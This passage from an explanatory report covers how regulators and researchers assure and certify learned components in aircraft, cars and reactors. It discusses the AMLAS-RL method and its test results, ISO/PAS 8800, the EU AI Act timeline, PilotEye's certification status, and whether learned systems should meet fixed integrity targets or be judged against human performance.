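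The guarantee covers only the table's grid points. An earlier version of the method also covered the inputs between them. It divided part of the horizontal problem into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check the network across each one. Where the tools couldn't verify the network, the system used the table instead. Neither version can correct a bad advisory in the original table. Both also depend on having a table, and nobody has a table of right answers for camera images.

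### AMLAS-RL and its delivery vehicle

When no such table exists, developers need another way to argue that a learned rule is safe. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, propose AMLAS-RL, a method for building a safety case for a learned policy while developing it. It has six stages:

1. Define the system's surroundings and the safety requirements that the policy has to meet.
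2. Translate them into requirements that the training team can use.
3. Plan the training, the developers' own tests and a separate verification.
4. Write the reward, train candidate policies and choose one.
5. Have an independent team verify the policy, using tests that the developers have not seen.
6. Install the policy in the full system, test it there and log its errors.

If the policy fails at any stage, the developers return to an earlier one. At the third stage, they plan how to generate experience, because in reinforcement learning the policy's actions help determine what data it gets. In conventional development, engineers would collect a fixed dataset at this stage.

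Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. It has to avoid one obstacle and limit its time in eight unsafe zones. The reward pays for progress towards the goal, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The developers ran 1,000 trials. The verification team ran 500 with random starting positions and another 250 that started close to the obstacle:

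| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Steps in unsafe zones (average) | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions that end in a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed the general tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the third stage. Independent verification was useful because it targeted a difficult situation that random tests seldom produced.

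However, the passing results are weaker than they look. A score of 60.8% over 500 trials is compatible with a true success rate of about 56% to 65%, so it doesn't establish that the policy meets the 60% requirement. The 20-step limit applies to every mission, but the tests compare it with an average. Many missions could exceed 20 steps even though the average is 15.5.

The verification team also built a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle and checked it with a model checker. The printed formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the first formula requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is presumably a slip in the paper, since the results are labeled correctly. In a real safety case, a correct proof of a wrong formula could fail to show that the system is safe.

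### Standards for learned driving systems

In cars, ISO 21448 covers harm that systems can cause without any fault, which includes many of the dangers of learned rules. It classifies driving situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For example, the roadworks without traffic cones where PlanT failed were an unknown hazard until researchers removed the cones. Developers have to search for unknown hazards, then fix the system or restrict where it operates, until the remaining risk is acceptable. It is hard to decide when the search has gone on long enough.

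ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It covers safety requirements for the learned part, the data, the safety argument and monitoring after release, much as EASA's framework does. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO can publish before a full international standard is ready.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the government does not approve driving software before a car goes on sale. The road safety regulator can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. Waymo's learned driving system could therefore enter service without the kind of approval that an airliner's software needs.

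### The FAA and the nuclear regulators

The FAA, like EASA, is adapting its existing principles to machine learning instead of replacing them, according to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. The FAA's roadmap favours gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. Methods for more critical uses are unsettled. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

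The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a five-year plan in 2023 to prepare its staff to review AI. In 2024, it joined the British and Canadian regulators in publishing principles for AI in nuclear plants. Neither document sets approval criteria for a learned reactor controller. Reactors need learned trip rules less than cars need learned vision, because sensors measure pressure and temperature directly and engineers can write down the limits.

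### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act classes many AI safety components of regulated products as high-risk and imposes duties on risk management, data and human oversight. These duties do not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation law so that future aviation rules must take the Act's requirements into account. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards doing this. The Act treats cars similarly.

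Under the Act's original text, the duties apply from August 2027 to products that the Act covers directly, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. AuntMinnieEurope's *Ethical AI in radiology* describes the delay as a proposal, while DI Europe's *Ethical AI* treats it as settled. Either way, the duties do not yet apply to these products in December 2026.

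The duties for AI safety components that help run road traffic or supply water, gas and electricity were originally due to apply from August 2026. Whether they apply now depends on whether the EU adopted the postponement in time.

### Has any learned function been certified for a flight-critical role?

No learned function appears to have been certified for a role where its failure could bring down an airliner. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have shown that some machine-learning systems, such as one that reads runway signs, are compatible with conventional processes up to Level C. They write that standard verification methods are insufficient at higher levels.

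The closest candidate is PilotEye, which uses a camera and a learned detector to warn pilots of other traffic, including birds and gliders that existing systems may not show. Its developer, Daedalean, was seeking Level C approval from the FAA and EASA. AIN (2025) reported in June that the regulators had completed two of four audits and that approval was likely by the end of the year. PilotEye was still in certification in October, according to AOPA, a pilots' association, and no approval appears to have been announced since. Even if approved, PilotEye would only advise the pilot.

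The learned controllers on NASA's F-15 and the X-62A controlled aircraft in flight, but only as part of experiments. The optimised table in ACAS Xa has an approved equipment standard, but engineers calculated the table from a model instead of training it.

### Integrity targets or comparison with humans

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI should meet the same certification standards as any other aircraft system, and that systems whose decisions nobody can trace are unsuitable. EASA likewise says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

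The alternative is to judge a learned rule by whether it causes less harm than the people it replaces. The case for this is strongest for road vehicles. At an average of 30 mph, the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3 million hours of driving. For the most serious hazards, ISO 26262 limits random hardware failures to about one per 100 million hours. If regulators applied that limit to deaths from all causes, a car ten times safer than human drivers would fail, with a death rate about three times the limit. Yet if such cars had done all the driving in the United States in 2013, they would have prevented roughly 29,000 deaths.

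Comparison with humans has weaknesses too. A good average safety record can hide a specific dangerous behavior that most attentive drivers would avoid, such as driving past a stopped school bus. The comparison is also much less useful in aviation, where the existing system of pilots and certified equipment is already very safe. At the 2022 rate of 0.11 fatal accidents per million flights, a new system would need about 27 million flights without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse.

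The National Academies' 2025 report gives some support to each side. Its committee has doubts about relying on statistical learning alone, which is a reason not to relax the standards just because average performance is good. But the committee also treats tolerable risk as a choice for engineers, companies, regulators and the public to make together, since tolerating too little risk can hold back innovation, even though tolerating too much harms safety.

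For cars, comparison with human drivers is a reasonable test of whether a service should stay on the road, provided that regulators also act on specific dangers. Regulators can't use it to decide whether to allow the first cars onto the road, because those cars haven't yet driven enough miles to make the comparison. They have to base that decision on simulation, closed-track tests, limits on where the cars drive, and whatever engineers can prove about the system.
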